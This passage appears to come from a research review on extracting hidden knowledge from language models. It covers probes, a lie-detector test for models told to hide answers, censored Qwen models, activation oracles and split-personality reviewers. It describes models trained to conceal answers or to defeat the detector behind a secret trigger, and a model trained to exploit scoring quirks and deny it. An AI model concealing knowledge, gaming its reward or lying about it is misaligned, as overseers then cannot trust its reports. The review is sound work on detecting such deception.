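| AUROC of m | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. They are right about a model that always says yes, but a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found. Gekhman and colleagues compared how answers were ranked, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. Recalling an obscure manufacturer may also differ from checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt.

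Comparing the probe with m helps locate a failure. If m ranks the answers well, the threshold is at fault. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the output. In a second task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a statement about the final position. With four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for m and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. With two or three moves, it was 0.59 for m and 0.70 for the probe.

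Some of the probe's success on the logic questions did not depend on logic. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible. When the invalid conclusion only swapped who did what, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted whether these conclusions were correct at least as well as probes did, because the models' typical mistake was to write a fragment.

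These controls make the study an unusually careful test of whether an answer comes from the model's own processing. The study doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe finds beyond m, or whether the probe makes the same mistakes as the model.

### Answers that a model conceals

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses multiple-choice questions in a way similar to a test that police examiners sometimes give. The examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible ones, and look for a stronger bodily response to the one the suspect recognises. In Dingeto's test, a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly when it has no reason to hide the answer. For each of a set of known questions, Dingeto takes the activations at the last token of each option and subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations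 for the right one. Averaging these differences across the questions gives a direction. On a new question, the option whose activations are furthest along this direction is the one the model supposedly recognises.

Dingeto then told eight models to contradict what they knew. The method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time on questions whose answers the models knew, but only 28% to 40% of the time on questions whose answers they didn't know, where guessing would give 25%. The comparison is useful because a probe that worked out the answers itself, or spotted the right option from its wording, should have done well on both sets of questions.

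It also partly tests whether a reporter repeats the model's errors, since the method did much worse where the model lacked the answer. However, the scores on unknown questions count only correct choices, so they don't show whether the method picked the same wrong option that the model would have given honestly. A match would be much stronger evidence that the method was reading the model's beliefs.

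The direction somewhat influences the model's answers. Adding it at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Dingeto could not show that the model needs the direction.

Another experiment used unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. In one case, the method's success rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to its 35% on unknown questions. But a low score doesn't show whether training erased the knowledge or the model never had it. The score can also be low when the model still has the knowledge. Dingeto trained one model to defeat the method, and the method's success rate dropped to the level of unknown questions, although the model could still answer when given a secret trigger.

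All of these models conceal answers because a researcher told or trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Chinese models whose developers train them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers to 90 questions on such subjects, but occasionally gave true ones. Over ten attempts, the smaller model revealed 26% of the reference facts before further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and 73% afterward. The new training data did not contain these facts, so the model must have had them already.

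This shows that the model has the information and can use it, but the evidence on whether the model believes it is mixed. Both models identified their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did when the prompt attributed those answers to another model. But when the smaller model was asked whether its last answer was inaccurate, it said yes more often after true answers than after false ones. One of the most effective prompts had the models write an "Unbiased AI" reply after a censored AI's reply. A model could do this by representing what foreign sources say without believing it.

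Casademunt and colleagues also trained linear probes on unrelated material, and these detected many of the false answers. They take this as further evidence that the models represent whether censored statements are true. However, each training pair contained the same sentence twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probes may have learned to detect that a model is under pressure to mislead. The owner of the SmartVault could use such probes to detect that pressure, but not to find out where the diamond is. The study tests whether a reporter works on deception it was not trained on, but not what the probe's direction represents or whether the model uses it.

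### Reporters that answer in words

A probe answers one question. ARC's reporter is supposed to answer any, and some researchers have tried to build one by training a language model to read another's activations. The task is called LatentQA, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it for a wide range of questions. An activation oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study, the target. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take a list of activations v from the target and add it to the oracle's own activations h, scaled to the same length:

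h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some it answered questions about instructions the target had received, in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the text that produced the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The hints are good evidence that a model has the word and uses it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the target followed instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The oracle got 59% of these instructions right, compared with 52%. This result is harder to interpret because the oracle might have recovered the coded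 text from the activations and decoded it itself.

The same worry applies to any fact that someone could infer from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared a LatentQA decoder with the same language model given only the prompt and the question. On six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, both averaged 64% accuracy with Llama. They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's for most kinds of fact.

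The researchers then trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that only the target would have the facts. The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time when a person's background fitted their name, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. When they made up the names and details themselves, it gave no correct answers, although the target had learned the facts.

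The reverse experiment is more revealing because it directly tests whether a reporter fails when the model doesn't know the answer. The decoder had learned about the invented people and the target had not, so a reporter of the target's knowledge should have failed completely. Instead, the decoder was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of detail. Each kind had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the lowest scores but hardly the highest. The decoder seems to have read the name from the activations and supplied the rest from its own memory.

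Karvonen and colleagues reply with a similar experiment in which their oracles had never seen the biographies. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained version scored about 5% on the open models. The extra correct answers must have come from the target model's activations, so the oracles sometimes convey information that is in neither the prompt nor their own knowledge.

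It is less clear how well the targets knew these facts. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no answer. If a person could name someone's favourite food but couldn't say whether it was pizza, it would be hard to tell whether they knew it. The oracles also often guess without showing doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training data and using activations from several layers at once, but still lists text reconstruction among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

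A reporter could avoid relying on a separate model's knowledge by sharing the target's weights. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights that researchers switch on after the model has answered, and trained them to review the answer honestly. The test model had been trained to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were supposedly scored, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. With the added weights on, the model correctly classified 96% of answers as exploiting a quirk or not, compared with 72% for an ordinary Llama model that saw only the text.

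That comparison shows that the reviewer draws on something the ordinary model lacks, but this could be the target's weights rather than its activations. In the most accurate version, the extra weights are active while the model rereads the whole exchange, so the reviewer works from new activations, not the ones that produced the answer. When Dietz and colleagues made it use the original activations, accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%. The better reviewer may therefore be recognising a trick in the text that the model itself learned. Such a reviewer would be good at finding the kinds of theft the predictor had learned to stage, but its verdict wouldn't show what the predictor had worked out about a particular theft.
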